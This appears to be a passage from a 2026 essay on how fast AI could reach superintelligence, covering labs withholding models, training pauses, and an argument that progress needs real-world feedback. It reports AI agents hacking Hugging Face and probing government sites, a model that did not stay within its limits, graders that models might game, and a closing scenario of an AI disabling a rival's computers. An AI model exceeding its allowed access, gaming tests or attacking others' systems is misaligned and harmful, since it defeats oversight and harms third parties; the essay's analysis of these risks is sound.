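OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September to a limited set of organisations before opening it to more customers. It reserved the model's most powerful hacking abilities for a small group of testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). It then shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model didn't reliably stay within the limits it was given, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Google also restricted early access to Gemini 4 Argon, according to 9to5Google's *Google announces Gemini 4 Argon as its new frontier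 model* (2026).

The companies are cautious because AI now finds software flaws faster than defenders can patch them, so a model skilled at finding flaws could help attackers if everyone had it. Anthropic's Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 serious flaws in its first weeks on a project to improve cyber defence.

Anthropic also had at least three unreleased models when METR visited, with training runs that finished between July and October, according to The Indian Express. Some delay is normal because companies need time to test new models. But these models, which Anthropic's researchers were using, changed METR's view of the trend. Without them, the estimated speed-up was about 1.7. thezvi says that someone who looked only at public models could still argue that progress had jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old pace.

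A fixed delay also matters more as research speeds up. If a company releases each model six months after finishing it, customers are six months of progress behind. If research then doubles in speed, the same delay leaves them behind by as much progress as used to take a year.

Withholding finished models makes the world more likely to look unchanged when superintelligence arrives, which supports the friction reply. Pausing training has the opposite effect because it gives the world more time to change. Suppose superintelligence is three years away and a new model takes two years to spread after its release. Any model that companies finish in the next year will have spread in time. If they hold back each new model for a year, only the models they have already finished will spread in time. If they keep releasing models but pause training for a year at the end of year two, superintelligence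 arrives in year four, and everything they finish before the pause can spread first.

The actual pauses have been much shorter. OpenAI paused some training after its agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (Ghaffary, *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*). One part of that pause lasted two weeks, which would delay superintelligence by two weeks at most. In late September, OpenAI announced a pause that also covered its most capable models' use of tools (Associated Press, *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, 2026). Such a pause also slows internal research, because agents can't run experiments without tools.

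Longer pauses would probably need an agreement. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him. METR's assessment covered the same weeks and found no slowdown at Anthropic. Anthropic says it would slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did so too, because stopping alone would mostly change which company was in front. But verification would be hard, because training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos.

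### Whether superintelligence needs deployment

Everything so far assumes that AI companies can build superintelligence without the rest of the world's help, but Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that they can't. If he is right, frictions that slow deployment also slow progress towards superintelligence, and the world has more time to change first.

Reed observes that AI becomes good at tasks it can practise. Code is text, so the internet contains huge numbers of finished programs for a model to learn from, but for most other work it contains only descriptions and advice. Reed compares training a model on these to training a chess program on commentary instead of games. He doubts that any AI company has data that could show which of several drone designs would help Ukraine most.

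Reed argues that even if a better AI could learn from far fewer examples, that wouldn't help where there are none. He also doesn't think companies can simulate the missing examples, because a simulation needs a reliable test of success. He cites a finding that human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automated graders accept on SWE-bench, a coding benchmark. An AI that improved itself against such tests might get better only at passing them. The essay's title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one once people make it their target.

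Reed also argues that some of the necessary information doesn't exist yet. Nobody knows what customers will choose until they choose it, so even a perfect simulator would have nothing to copy. He responds similarly to the idea that an AI could be deployed without this knowledge and learn everything on the job. To develop an AI that learns so well, he argues, researchers would need to test it on a wide range of real problems.

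Defenders of a fast takeoff can reply that coding and AI research supply enough feedback. *Lab vs. Life* contrasts Waymo, whose cars took about 20 years of development and slow field trials, with AlphaZero, which became better at chess than any human after three hours of playing against itself. AI research is somewhere in between, because experiments take computing power and time, but an AI can run them in a data centre and measure the results. Defenders also suggest that an AI with superhuman coding skills might have learned to plan and correct itself in ways that help in other fields.

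Anthropic's records support the first part of this reply. On a test of speeding up training code, Claude's average speed-up rose from about 3× in May 2025 to about 52× in April 2026. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to reach 4×. Anthropic warns that the size of the speed-up depends on how inefficient the original code was, but the improvement between models is clear.

Another experiment supports both sides. Anthropic gave AI agents an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. In a week, two researchers had closed about 23 percent of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best possible result. The agents closed 97 percent, using about 800 hours of work and $18,000 of computing. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the agents' method didn't transfer cleanly to the large models that Anthropic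 sells. Reed would expect this kind of failure. With more computing, though, the agents could have gotten the missing feedback inside the company by testing their ideas on the larger models, without involving customers.

There is less evidence that skill at research carries over to running a company or winning an election. Reed says that AI companies would have shown clearer signs of such general learning by now if their current training methods produced it. The companies still pay engineers to build separate training exercises for individual weaknesses, which gives his argument some support.

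Even if Reed is right about feedback, that isn't enough to support the continuity argument. An AI company may be able to learn a trade from a few customers, but it would need most of them to transform that trade. Waymo taught its cars to drive with a fleet that is still too small to affect Uber much. A company could likewise learn medicine from a few hospitals in a permissive country or, as Reed himself suggests, run its own businesses in one industry after another. Slow feedback would then delay superintelligence by the time it takes to collect experience, which might be much shorter than the time everyone else takes to adopt the result.

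A pivotal act might not require superintelligence. An AI that was superhuman only at programming, hacking and AI research would not count as superintelligent, because it might still be poor at medicine or management. But it could practise those three skills inside a data centre, and they might be enough to disable a rival's computers.
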